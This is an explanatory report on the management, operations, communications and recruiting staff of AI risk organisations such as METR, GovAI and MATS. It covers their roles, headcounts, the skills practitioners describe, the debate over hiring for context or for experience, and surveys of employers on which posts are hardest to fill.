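# What management, operations and communications staff contribute to organisations working on AI risk

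## What the non-research staff of AI risk organisations do

An AI risk organisation is a nonprofit, university centre, government institute or company team that aims to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. METR, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, measures what the newest AI systems can do and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, and PauseAI and ControlAI are advocacy groups. MATS is a ten-week training fellowship in which newcomers do research under established mentors. Some AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams.

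Most of these organisations exist to produce research or researchers. They also need people to find the researchers, pay them, keep their projects on schedule and explain the results to outsiders. These non-research roles cover management, operations, communications, recruiting, events and programme work. People in the field often call the staff who fill them generalists, meaning people who can plan and run many kinds of project, though the word fits some specialist posts badly, such as general counsel.

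Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running. Zurek's examples in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) include managing contracts, answering the shared mailbox and paying salaries on time. Field-building is the work of bringing people, money and institutions into the field, for instance through fellowships, career advice or guidance to donors. The two overlap a good deal. The whole purpose of MATS is field-building, for example, but housing and supporting each group of fellows takes a lot of operations work.

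### The main posts

The chief operating officer (COO) is usually the most senior of these staff. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a COO makes strategic decisions with the other leaders and then builds the systems to carry them out, such as the management structure and the processes for hiring and pay. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to implement the advice. Some COOs also manage external relationships. In March 2025, METR's COO, a former McKinsey partner, oversaw operations and led the organisation's dealings with AI companies, other evaluators and funders, according to his METR staff profile, *Rajiv Dattani*.

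A chief of staff helps one leader get more done. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings, handle the inbox and work on many projects at once. Others take over a fixed part of the leader's work, such as a hiring round. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that running a hiring round and drafting public statements had been valuable largely because it freed the chief executive to deal with more urgent strategic questions. The duties vary between organisations. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that researches AI policy, the chief of staff helps the director with daily decisions, keeps an overview of the programmes and manages the non-research staff, according to his GovAI profile, *Georg Arndt*. At other organisations, a COO would do much of this work.

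Operations generalists do whatever their organisation needs to function. At MATS, one of them deals with fellows' housing problems, and the London office manager looks after facilities, health and safety, and suppliers. In a small organisation, one person may do all of this and the accounts.

A recruiting lead runs hiring rounds but does much of the job between them. Good recruiters build networks, approach promising people directly, work out with colleagues what a post requires and design tests for it. They can also refer strong runners-up to other organisations. At MATS, a recruiting lead hires staff, while a member of the programme team finds and selects fellows and matches them with mentors.

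Programme managers propose, design and run fellowships, workshops, events or publications. They also decide what would count as success and track the results. Research managers do something similar for individual pieces of research, which they plan, support and review without leading the science. MATS's advert *Research Manager* describes days spent talking to fellows and mentors about what a project needs, commenting on papers, and checking that there is a realistic plan for finishing the project. The role is hard to classify as research or non-research, because research managers need to understand the research reasonably well, and many at MATS have doctorates, but they work on other people's papers.

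A communications lead decides how the organisation presents itself and its findings to the public, the press and possible recruits. Few organisations seem to have more than one or two people working on communications. At CSER, as of January 2025, one administrator handled both communications and events. The communications lead at MATS joined its London operations team in July 2026, where she organised a symposium and arranged pensions for the British staff. She is now building a communications team.

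### Hard ops, soft ops and multipliers

People in the field divide operations into two kinds. Hard ops are standard professional functions such as payroll, law and accounts. Soft ops are functions such as programme or talent management, which require judgement about the field. The distinction matters mainly for hiring. According to Zurek, organisations can typically fill hard ops posts from outside the AI risk community, but soft ops posts usually require a working knowledge of AI risk and of the organisations involved.

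The distinction between hard and soft ops describes tasks better than people. METR's job advert *Head of Operations* included overseeing payroll and accounting, which is hard ops, but also agreeing priorities with the leadership, running fundraising drives and helping to set up new teams. Recruiting also involves both kinds of work, since drawing up an employment contract is hard ops but judging whether a candidate understands the organisation's aims is soft.

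The usual argument for these posts is that they are multipliers, meaning that they raise other people's output. Suppose a manager makes each of ten researchers 10% more productive. That adds as much as one extra researcher of the same quality. With three researchers, the same manager adds only 0.3 of one. The argument is therefore stronger for bigger teams, and it depends heavily on the percentage. 80,000 Hours claims that a great operator can multiply a whole team's output, but gives no figure for the effect. It also says that a badly run organisation squanders its resources, so a poor hire in one of these posts can do more damage than a poor researcher.

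Research managers at MATS call themselves amplifiers, and MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertises a post leading three or four of them as a way to multiply their impact further. This is plausible, since MATS has 28 research managers who need training and supervision. But a senior manager affects research only through a research manager and then a fellow, so the effect shrinks if either of them gets little out of the help.

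### From one pair of hands to departments

Most of these posts are recent. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005, was one of the first places to study risks from advanced AI, and in its early years it had a director and only three other salaried researchers. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that money was so tight that they took on less relevant research to pay the bills. At the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), one employee who arrived in December 2009 was largely responsible for starting monthly board meetings, compiling financial reports, tracking the costs of the annual conference and looking for sponsors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the organisation more professional.

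An organisation of five people still works in much the same way. Its COO, if it has one, runs the hiring rounds, books the venues, and sends the payroll and taxes to an outside consultant. Almost everyone in operations at this size is a generalist who needs to know something about the field, because there is nobody else to ask.

METR's job adverts show how operations roles change as an organisation grows towards 30 staff. At about 20 staff, METR wanted a head of operations who would report to the COO and start with one or two direct reports, plus contractors for things like cybersecurity, legal compliance and audits. The salary range of $209,000 to $276,000 gives some idea of how senior the post was. In *Operations Lead*, written when the team numbered about 25, METR told applicants that they would be building many processes from scratch. By 2025, METR's *Director of Operations* described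 a job managing about five people across legal, finance, IT, people operations (the field's usual term for human resources), business operations and recruiting. With fewer people than functions, most of them were presumably still covering more than one.

When an organisation grows to somewhere between 30 and 100 people, its non-research functions become teams that need managers. GovAI, with about 60 people on its staff list, has reached this point. Its *Team* page in November 2026 lists six people working on talent and hiring, three on people operations and four on support for executives. GovAI was hiring its first team leads within operations as recently as June that year, according to its job advert *People Operations Manager*. MATS, with about 70 people, has separate staff for operations, programmes, finance, people, security and communications. It also has a community team that looks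 after fellows' well-being and a group that manages the computing power fellows use.

AISI advertises on its *Careers* page for a workplace technology team, which is part of business operations within the talent and operations directorate. Because AISI is in government, applicants for non-technical posts must meet civil service nationality rules, though it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality.

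As an organisation grows, the work of its senior staff changes too. A COO who used to run events now hires a director of operations to oversee the people who run them. Jobs below that level get narrower, and many, such as those in finance, stop requiring any knowledge of AI risk. More organisations are likely to grow in this way soon. 80,000 Hours knows of at least one nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

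### How many people do this work

According to Zurek, nobody has published a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026 that covers operations staff and field-builders as well as researchers, and somebody should. In April 2026, people who run training programmes in the field roughly estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work, compared with a few thousand researchers. They know the field well, but they gave no method.

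The most detailed count is from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese used an AI research tool to search for organisations, then visited their websites. "Non-technical" here means policy, governance and advocacy, and many of the people in that category are researchers, so the 500 is not a count of non-research staff. Operations staff are included in both figures, since the estimates often cover everyone at an organisation. MATS, for instance, counts as 20 full-time equivalents of technical research, though most of its staff support research done by others. McAleese agreed with a commenter who objected that the analysis really measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations.

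The technical list has smaller problems too. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40, and a commenter suggested that Chinese institutes were missing. The total is also hard to reconcile with the April 2026 estimate. McAleese found technical staff growing at 21% a year, and at that rate 600 people would not become a few thousand in seven months. The gap is more likely due to different definitions of the field than to an error in one source.

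A 2022 calculation estimated the number of people in supporting roles separately. It took the ratio of researchers to total staff at organisations with enough data and applied it to the rest of the field, which gave a mean of 770 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 2,357.

The range is narrower for people who decide on AI safety grants. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide. This is still one insider's figure, but the group is small enough for an insider to know much of it.

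Staff are easier to count at individual organisations. The table sorts them by the job titles on the team pages of GovAI, METR and Epoch AI (*We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*), a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Organisation | Date of page | Research or technical staff | Research managers | Operations and other non-research staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
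| GovAI | 19 November 2026 | 27 | 5 | 28 |
| METR | 24 November 2026 | 25 | none listed | 7 |
| Epoch AI | 20 April 2026 | 11 | none listed | 4 |

The GovAI figures exclude affiliates and board members, and the 28 include the executive director and a policy adviser. The METR figures cover only its technical and operations teams. Epoch AI also has an executive director and seven software and design staff, who fit neither category well.

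Non-research staff make up almost half of GovAI's list, or 55% if research managers are included. Operations staff make up about 22% of the two METR teams and 17% of Epoch AI. The organisations' different work probably explains part of the gap, since GovAI runs a fellowship in Washington and has a hiring team. MATS differs even more, since 28 of its 71 staff biographies are of research managers and the fellows who do the research are not on the staff. These organisations are far too few to give a ratio for the field, and their team pages don't list the outside lawyers, accountants and IT contractors who do a good deal of the hard ops.

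## Practitioners' accounts of the skills the work demands

Almost everything written about what these jobs require comes from people who hold them or hire for them. The two fullest lists of skills both come from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, first published in March 2018, draws on 12 people who had worked in operations, often as leaders, at places including the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CSER. Some of the 12 worked elsewhere in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which much of the AI risk field grew. The newer list is part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide to senior posts.

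### Skills and the tasks that need them

In 2018, 80,000 Hours rated the ability to build systems at least as highly as the good memory and eye for detail that people usually expect of operations staff, though it agreed that those help. In its example, a colleague asks for access to a shared document. A good operations person grants it quickly. An outstanding one also works out why the colleague couldn't already open the file, and changes how the organisation names and shares documents so that people no longer need to ask. Its 2026 example is a ticketing system or staff handbook that can handle 1,000 questions as well as it handles 10. 80,000 Hours adds that such systems only work if people use them, so whoever builds one also has to listen to the staff and win them over.

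In *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Singh, then executive assistant to Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that good operations people like to build systems that make their own jobs redundant. She distinguished this from administration, by which she meant working inside a system you can't change, such as a government department's forms. Operations staff at a university do a lot of this kind of administration, so a talent for redesigning systems is presumably less useful there than at an independent nonprofit.

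Tara Mac Aulay, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave 80,000 Hours an example from her first job, at a chain restaurant when she was 15. On her own initiative, she reorganised staff scheduling and stock control, and cut staff costs by 30%. Wiblin and Harris also quote her disagreeing that operations work mainly frees up other people's time. She thinks a good operations person can find the bottlenecks that stop an organisation from doing a different kind of work altogether.

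Setting priorities matters because the requests never run out. For five or six months Singh was almost alone in operations at an institute of about 20 people, and she felt that anything left undone was her fault. An organiser of effective altruism conferences describes days of ten or more planned tasks with many small unplanned ones in between, and thinks people who find switching between tasks tiring would struggle. The operations manager of an incubator for AI safety organisations advises planning for at most 80% of one's capacity, because something always goes wrong.

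For senior staff, prioritising means comparing what a project would achieve with what it would cost and what else the same people could do. The right annual budget, for example, depends on how fast the staff expect AI to change. A team that expects AI to transform the economy within three years has little reason to sign a ten-year lease or build up a large reserve, and may want to pay extra for people who can start immediately. If the team is wrong, it could run out of money while its work still matters. Somebody therefore has to choose which forecast to plan around, though an accountant with no interest in AI forecasts can keep the books for either plan.

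80,000 Hours describes delegating as setting clear goals, staying involved, giving feedback and holding people to account. In junior posts it more often means knowing when to call a specialist. When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had to find out quickly how it affected the data they collected from events and online forms. They had to learn enough about the law to ask their pro bono lawyers useful questions, and then changed the organisation's terms and conditions.

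The need for reliability is clearest in payroll, where one missed payment is a serious failure. Carrick Flynn, who started at the Future of Humanity Institute as an office manager and moved into research management, thought reliability might be the most important trait. "I'd take 10 slow steady hands over one speed demon who drops things," he told 80,000 Hours. He reasoned that if you have to check whether someone has done a task, part of your attention is still on it.

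Recruiters show their judgement in how they design a work test, a sample of the job that candidates do before any job offer. The recruiter first has to get colleagues to agree on what separates a good candidate from an adequate one, which is hard when nobody has held the post before, and then find a task that reveals the difference. For an operations post, this might be an inbox with more requests than anyone could answer in the time allowed, so that candidates have to choose which ones to leave.

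The field also expects staff to reason openly about uncertainty by making rough numerical estimates of what a project will achieve, giving a range instead of a single figure, and showing the steps so that colleagues can criticise them. A programme manager who proposes a conference might estimate how many guests will change their plans because of it, and check the estimate afterwards. 80,000 Hours says such reasoning matters more in AI safety than elsewhere because the work produces little feedback. A conference organiser, for example, may never learn whether the event reduced any risk.

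### The 2018 and 2026 lists compared

| 2018 list | Closest item in the 2026 list |
| --- | --- |
| Optimisation mindset; systems thinking; pleasure in systems that run smoothly | Building operating systems |
| Prioritising | Strategic thinking and prioritising |
| Planning; organisation and reliability | Execution |
| Communication | Good relationships with staff and their support for changes |
| Staying calm; learning quickly; attention to detail | None |
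| None | Delegating; hiring |
| Fit with effective altruism | AI safety knowledge and motivation; analytical reasoning |

Most of the differences probably arise because the lists describe different jobs. The 2018 list covers everyone in operations, including office managers and assistants, and 80,000 Hours noted then that posts with management duties would need further skills. The 2026 list is for chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and others who hand payroll to someone else. They still need to stay calm when a visa falls through, but they need to be able to delegate more.

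The last row of the table looks like a real change. In 2018 the ideal candidate shared the values of effective altruism and had connections in the movement. By 2026 employers wanted knowledge of AI safety and a commitment to it. Even in 2018, not all of the 12 considered fit with the movement as important as 80,000 Hours did, though they all considered it useful.

Lists like these are good evidence of what the work consists of, since the people who do it know which tasks go wrong, but weaker evidence of what makes someone good at it. The 12 people in 2018 had mostly done well, and nobody compared them with people who had done badly, many of whom may also have been calm and liked checklists.

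### Interviews with employers in 2026

In 2026 two people who were trying to move into the field themselves set out to learn what its employers wanted. They contacted about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. When they published, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response, so the findings rest on about seven people. At least five more interviews were under way. The participants were senior staff, including leaders of operations, finance and hiring, who gave their personal views. Most worked in field-building or governance, and the interviewers said that they had not yet spoken to enough people at technical organisations.

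The interviewers asked how organisations found candidates, how they judged fit, which roles were hardest to fill, which skills were hardest to find, and whether the field as a whole had a shortage. They then labelled transcript passages by theme and compared the themes across interviews. An AI model helped with the first round of labels, which the interviewers checked by hand. They had also read more than 15 published sources and talked informally with at least ten generalists who were trying to enter the field.

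Both interviewers were paying for their own career change into these jobs, which they said biased them towards seeing a gap. They had also started with a solution in mind, a fellowship for generalists, which may have affected how they weighed what they heard. They described all their findings as directional, and a sample of about seven people could hardly support firmer conclusions.

Of the interviewers' six observations, the one they trusted most was that personal connections are the only reliable way into these jobs. Four participants said outright that they mostly hired through people they knew, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds had worked less well. Participants said AI tools had made written applications a poor guide to whether someone can think clearly. Hiring managers who had spent their careers in the field also found it hard to judge a background in consulting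 or government. Researchers can see a route from a course to a fellowship to a job, but the interviewers found nothing similar for generalists.

The shortage affected some organisations more than others. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the roles they matched in a year were close to AI safety operations. But someone at a small, established research organisation said hiring for operations was not one of its main problems, because a referral had filled its most recent gap. Referrals may well solve the problem for one organisation while excluding candidates without connections.

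All the participants said the field lacked people with experience outside it. They wanted people who knew how businesses and government institutions work and could talk to those who don't share the field's vocabulary. They saw no shortage of keen junior candidates. One said that colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in.

Even so, organisations mostly hired from within, and two participants described problems this had caused. At one organisation, people with no operations background ran operations as if it were research, and others had to correct the results and give them extra training. At another, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage from external courses and AI tools. The participant with the most direct hiring experience said the best sign in an operations candidate was having worked at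 another nonprofit, where people get used to compliance duties and funding cycles.

One participant said that organisations lacked written procedures as well as people, a problem the interviewers had not expected. This person had worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, so they had to trace its history through former staff. If this is common, the field has often lacked the skill that practitioners praise most, building systems. A new hire who wrote nothing down would not help much, because their knowledge would leave with them.

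The last observation was that employers had no shared criteria for these posts. Some looked first for commitment to the mission and others for professional competence, so one employer could rate a candidate highly while another barely noticed them.

One critic objected that the interviewers had asked only people inside the field, even though established industries might have solved the same hiring problems long ago. The interviewers accepted the point and said they would follow it up.

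### Context or experience first

The argument for putting context first is that staff make decisions that depend on it. One defender says that a programme manager in a small organisation makes highly strategic judgement calls every week, and that people without a good mental model of AI safety tend to get them wrong. 80,000 Hours says that ordinary nonprofit experience may not help, because a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years, or that its work will mainly benefit future digital minds, will spend its money differently from a typical charity. The team's beliefs about AI also affect which media outlets its staff should work with, which donors they should approach and how much bad publicity they should risk.

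A research leader who helps to hire senior operations staff gave three examples of questions from their own work: whether to recruit junior or senior researchers, who the research was for, and whether to encourage or discourage working at weekends. This leader valued advice from experienced outsiders but felt they had to check it before following it, except on really obvious things. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy, such as how to budget if powerful AI may arrive soon.

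The main argument for hiring mission-aligned staff is that they are less likely to leave. 80,000 Hours reported in 2018 that people who were less interested in effective altruism were much more likely to leave their jobs, though it gave no figures. Singh told Wiblin and Harris that when operations staff leave, the organisation loses their relationships and unwritten knowledge. An organisation may also want to promote the people it hires. An accountant with no interest in AI risk may be happy to stay an accountant, but a programme manager probably expects to be promoted.

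The case for putting experience first, as several participants in the 2026 interviews described it, is that a competent senior professional can pick up enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, while professional judgement and outside relationships take years, sometimes decades, to build. Their best example was a senior professional with no AI safety experience who joined one organisation to handle its dealings with other institutions. This person learned enough in weeks and, according to the participant who gave the example, made the organisation far more efficient.

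People on this side also argue that much of the work needs little context. For example, a programme manager producing a training course can look after the schedule, staffing, budget and quality, and hire an expert to write the content. One operations worker thought ordinary operations experience, from companies or nonprofits, was directly relevant to 90% of what they did each day, though they would still prefer a colleague who shared the mission. OpenAI seems to hire this way. When advertising for a programme manager in its safety operations, it told applicants that deep subject expertise was helpful but not required, and that the strongest candidates would learn quickly and show excellent judgement.

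People who think context matters doubt that new hires can learn it in weeks. One community organiser thought it would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which hardly any organisation provides, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards. The organiser thought it was easy to reduce each school of thought to a few bullet points and believe that you understand it. The organiser admitted to having made this mistake, and to having little management experience. The research leader worried that a senior hire who rejects the beliefs behind an organisation's strategy would keep disagreeing with it, and that the leaders would keep overruling them.

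An outside manager with about nine years' experience, who had run teams of more than 20, replied that leaders who keep overruling a colleague are probably not listening. This manager thought that every organisation believes its situation is unique and few are right. Someone who has seen many workplaces, for example, has a better idea of what weekend work does to staff. Other people who put experience first add that candidates mostly share the organisation's aims already, because few would accept the field's low salaries and obscurity if they didn't care about the problem. This is less convincing where the pay is good. METR's head of operations post, at more than $200,000 a year, could easily attract people who just wanted a well-paid job.

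Much of the disagreement disappears once the job is specified. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that outsiders fit in most easily when the job has clear steps, when the post is temporary or remote, and when the organisation is large and established. Even jobs with clear steps can be hard to fill, though, as several organisations had struggled to find a good bookkeeper.

The success story from the interviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved dealing with outside institutions, where outside experience should help most. The interviewers reported no similar success in a post that involved setting an organisation's priorities. Outsiders do sometimes get such posts. Wiblin and Harris mention that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had recently hired a former senior member of Hillary Clinton's campaign as director of operations, but they don't say how the hire worked out.

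Participants disagreed most clearly about research managers. One said that a strong project manager without research context would struggle in the role. Another said that such a person would learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. The first view seems more plausible for research managers than it would for office managers, because the job involves judging research plans.

A small organisation could also split the two kinds of knowledge between two people. On weekend work, for example, the leader knows the organisation's goals and an experienced operations manager knows what long hours do to a team. This only works if each respects what the other knows.

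### Telling alignment from context

The argument is harder to settle because employers often treat context and mission alignment as one thing. A communications worker in another industry described having context without alignment. They understood the company's product, why it existed and who the important people were, but didn't think much of it and would probably leave for a better job. Someone else may care a great deal about AI risk but have only just started reading about it. In an interview, this candidate may sound indifferent because they don't yet know the field's vocabulary, while someone who has learned it may sound more committed than they are.

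Knowledge of AI safety is easily mistaken for commitment to it because both usually come from the same experience. Someone who has spent years around AI safety organisations will know a lot about them, and that history also suggests that the person cares. 80,000 Hours describes applications and interviews that test knowledge of AI safety and interest in it together, after which unsuccessful candidates get a vague rejection. Khvostov, who writes from outside the field, distinguishes generalists from "legible generalists", whose abilities insiders know how to recognise. He points out that the field's material also assumes familiarity with British or American career norms and a particular style of public reasoning, which has little to do with knowledge or commitment.

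The distinction between context and alignment matters because an organisation can teach context through reading groups, conferences and mentoring, if anyone has the time, but it probably can't teach people to care. Participants who put alignment first were therefore willing to take candidates with little context. Both they and their opponents thought people could learn about the field on the job, so the strongest demand for prior context came from elsewhere, mainly from leaders who wanted help with strategy straight away.

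### Work tests

Participants came closest to agreement on work tests. Whatever they thought about value alignment, they relied mainly on a practical test when hiring for operations. This partly avoids the disagreement over alignment, because the employer can judge a candidate's work without guessing at their values. It also lets outsiders show skills that a hiring manager might miss on a CV.

But the interviewers had early signs that some tests may not measure the skills the job needs. A test lasting a few hours can show whether someone sets sensible priorities and writes clearly. It can't show whether they will still be reliable after six months, which Flynn would have cared about most, or whether colleagues will use the systems they build. A take-home test also has the same weakness as a written application, since an AI tool could do much of it.

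Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting and consulting are an underused and low-risk way for an organisation to try out someone's work before hiring them. But the experienced people employers say they most want often have jobs and families, and can't easily take on a second project.

If context matters most, people from outside should make worse decisions about strategy, and if experience matters most, people from inside should be worse at running the organisation. Nobody has tested either prediction systematically. An employer could start by scoring candidates separately on context, alignment and experience, then comparing the scores with their performance a year later. This would only cover the people it hired, because employers rarely find out how rejected candidates would have done.

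## Surveys of employers on which posts are hard to fill

Since 2016, several organisations have asked employers which people they most need or can't find. The early surveys covered the whole effective altruism movement, so only some respondents worked on AI.

### The effective altruism surveys

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 effective altruist organisations about their hiring needs (*What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?*, 2017). Web developers and engineers were in demand that year, but hardly anyone asked for them a year later, so answers like these can go out of date quickly.

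The larger 2017 survey, reported in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), collected answers from 38 people, most of whom filled it in at a forum for effective altruism leaders in California. Only six of the people 80,000 Hours approached didn't answer. Respondents chose skills from a list twice, once for their own organisation and once for the movement as a whole, and 80,000 Hours added the two counts. It repeated the survey in June 2018 with 37 people, about two-thirds of those it asked, and published the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

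| Skill | 2017 (own organisation + movement) | 2018 (own organisation + movement) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 10 + 13 = 23 | 20 + 21 = 41 |
| Management | 15 + 18 = 33 | 20 + 17 = 37 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 + 13 = 33 | 19 + 14 = 33 |
| AI technical expertise | 9 + 14 = 23 | 11 + 19 = 30 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 + 6 = 16 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Communications, other than marketing and public figures | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

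The totals count choices rather than people, so someone who chose operations both times counts twice. In 2018, leaders chose operations, management and generalist research almost equally often for their own organisations. Operations had a higher total than research mainly because of what leaders thought the rest of the movement needed.

Operations rose from the middle of the list to the top in one year, but some of that rise may not reflect a change in hiring needs. In March 2018, three months before the second survey, 80,000 Hours had published a guide that called operations work one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, and some respondents had probably read it. 80,000 Hours also seems to have split the top answer of 2017, a mixture of good judgement and wide knowledge, into several smaller ones, which made it easier for operations to come first. Still, the number of leaders who wanted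 operations staff for their own organisation doubled, and leaders should know their own organisation's needs better than the movement's. One had written in 2017, "We desperately need top-notch operations people."

Leaders in 2017 also explained why organisations with money didn't simply pay more. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would expect a rise too. Another thought that the right people hardly existed. A third thought they did exist, but that organisations struggled to reach the point of trusting and training them. These comments were about staff of every kind. They describe different problems, any of which would cause a leader to report a shortage. 80,000 Hours added a note to both surveys in 2019 saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was more useful to name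 the particular skills a problem needed.

Neither survey contains much information about AI risk organisations in particular. Roughly ten of the 37 people surveyed in 2018 worked at AI companies or at institutes that studied risks from AI. The others worked on subjects such as animal welfare, global poverty and building the movement.

### Surveys of the AI risk field

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. They asked which groups the field should try harder to reach. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Because the question was about outreach, the ranking is weak evidence of which posts are hard to fill. In free comments, some respondents wanted "senior researchers and executors" for technical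 work and people with communication skills for governance.

MATS interviewed 31 people in the first half of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It sorted the people the interviewees wanted into three types. Connectors come up with new lines of research that link theory and experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are best at managing people and projects, or at communicating. MATS counts most field-building staff, including its own, as Amplifiers. The type covers research managers and many generalists, but not accountants.

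The need for Amplifiers depended on the organisation's size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted Iterators, since money was short and the founders could usually do the managing. As organisations approached 20 staff, they developed a strong need for people to manage staff, projects and research. MATS ranked Amplifiers first for organisations with 10 to 30 staff. Safety teams at the large AI companies put Iterators first and Amplifiers second.

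A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, disagreed with the ranking for AI companies. In April 2024 that team had called managers its most important hire and said a lack of them would probably limit its growth. One of the MATS interviewers saw no contradiction, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so an employer can want far more Iterators than managers and still be unable to take them on without more managers. Many interviewees had said things like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them", plus one or two Connectors.

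*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, again covered effective altruism as a whole. At another leaders' meeting, 25 people rated from one to seven how valuable various skills would be to recruit for over five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. Management and media experience also scored well, while most technical skills scored lower. Respondents disagreed about most skills, but less about leadership and operations. The high score for media experience is less convincing because the organisers had invited some people specifically for their work in communications or fundraising. A shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven replies.

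*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises what 38 leaders told Barnes and Benjamin Todd about hiring specifically for AI risk. Employers had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Barnes gave no counts, so we can't tell how many leaders mentioned each group. The copy on 80,000 Hours' website, *Survey results*, lists the training that leaders recommended. Apart from introductory courses run by BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI risk, every programme on the list is a research or policy fellowship. Several leaders suggested working at a startup to gain operations experience.

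In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and got a different answer. Technical organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Many talented newcomers were arriving, but each senior researcher could take on only a few before the quality of supervision fell. Organisations therefore hired only people who needed little help, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues who had worked with a candidate. Some larger organisations could supervise more people but couldn't get approval for new posts. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, described the report as a synthesis of impressions, and he had spoken to fewer people in governance than in technical work.

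BlueDot talked to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026). The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. BlueDot gave engineering, research, communications and policy leads as examples. The communications lead it described has managed large budgets, makes good material for particular audiences and has engaged seriously with AI safety. None of the examples was an operations post, although most of what the managers asked for would describe a good head of operations.

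Also in 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that its own survey and one by a grantmaker had found the same posts hardest to fill: chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior jobs managing people or programmes. It doesn't name the grantmaker, link to the results or say how many people answered, and the grantmaker doesn't seem to have published its survey. If 80,000 Hours' own survey is the one with 38 leaders, the newsletter reported more mixed results from it. The newsletter listed chiefs of staff among four scarce groups, the other three unrelated to operations, and didn't mention chief operating officers or directors of operations.

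| Survey | Answers | What it asked about | Top answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 19 | Groups to reach | Information security experts |
| MATS, early 2024 | 31 | Talent needs | Iterators, but Amplifiers at organisations of 10 to 30 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 25, plus 7 | Value of skills to the whole movement | Leadership and strategy |
| Barnes, 2025 | 38 | Hardest people to find | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know the field |
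| MATS, late 2025 | 23 | Talent needs and limits on hiring | Senior researchers who can supervise |
| BlueDot, 2026 | More than 10 | Hiring needs | People who can lead work independently |
| Unnamed grantmaker, cited in 2026 | Unpublished | Hardest posts to fill | Senior operations and management |

### One shortage or two

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. An employer may need researchers most and still find a chief of staff harder to hire. Some also comes from who answered, since employers presumably notice vacancies on their own teams first. MATS spoke mostly to people in technical research, who named researchers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* was published by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is itself short of grantmakers.

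These shortages are arguably all one shortage, of people who can direct other people's work. MATS began its 2024 interviews because people kept saying that the field mainly lacked research leadership. It found this partly true, mostly at medium-sized organisations, where the ability to work with people still often mattered more than research vision. Several growing organisations told MATS that they needed someone collaborative, but that this person didn't need research vision because their existing leaders had it.

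Operations staff can also give senior researchers more time to supervise. Suppose a senior researcher spends one day a week on hiring and budgets, and supervising a newcomer takes half a day a week. An operations manager who takes over all the hiring and budgets gives the researcher time to supervise two more newcomers. A second operations manager would free no more of the researcher's time, and neither manager could tell a newcomer whether an experiment is worth running.

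Amplifiers and senior safety researchers also come from different places. In 2024 MATS thought that the general job market had a good supply of Amplifiers, and that organisations often hired them with little experience of AI safety. However, too few were moving into the field. Organisations can't recruit senior safety researchers from the general job market, because people mostly learn the work by doing it. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* accordingly treats the shortages of senior researchers and senior operators as separate. This seems largely right, because a campaign to attract experienced managers would do little for an organisation that needs research supervisors.

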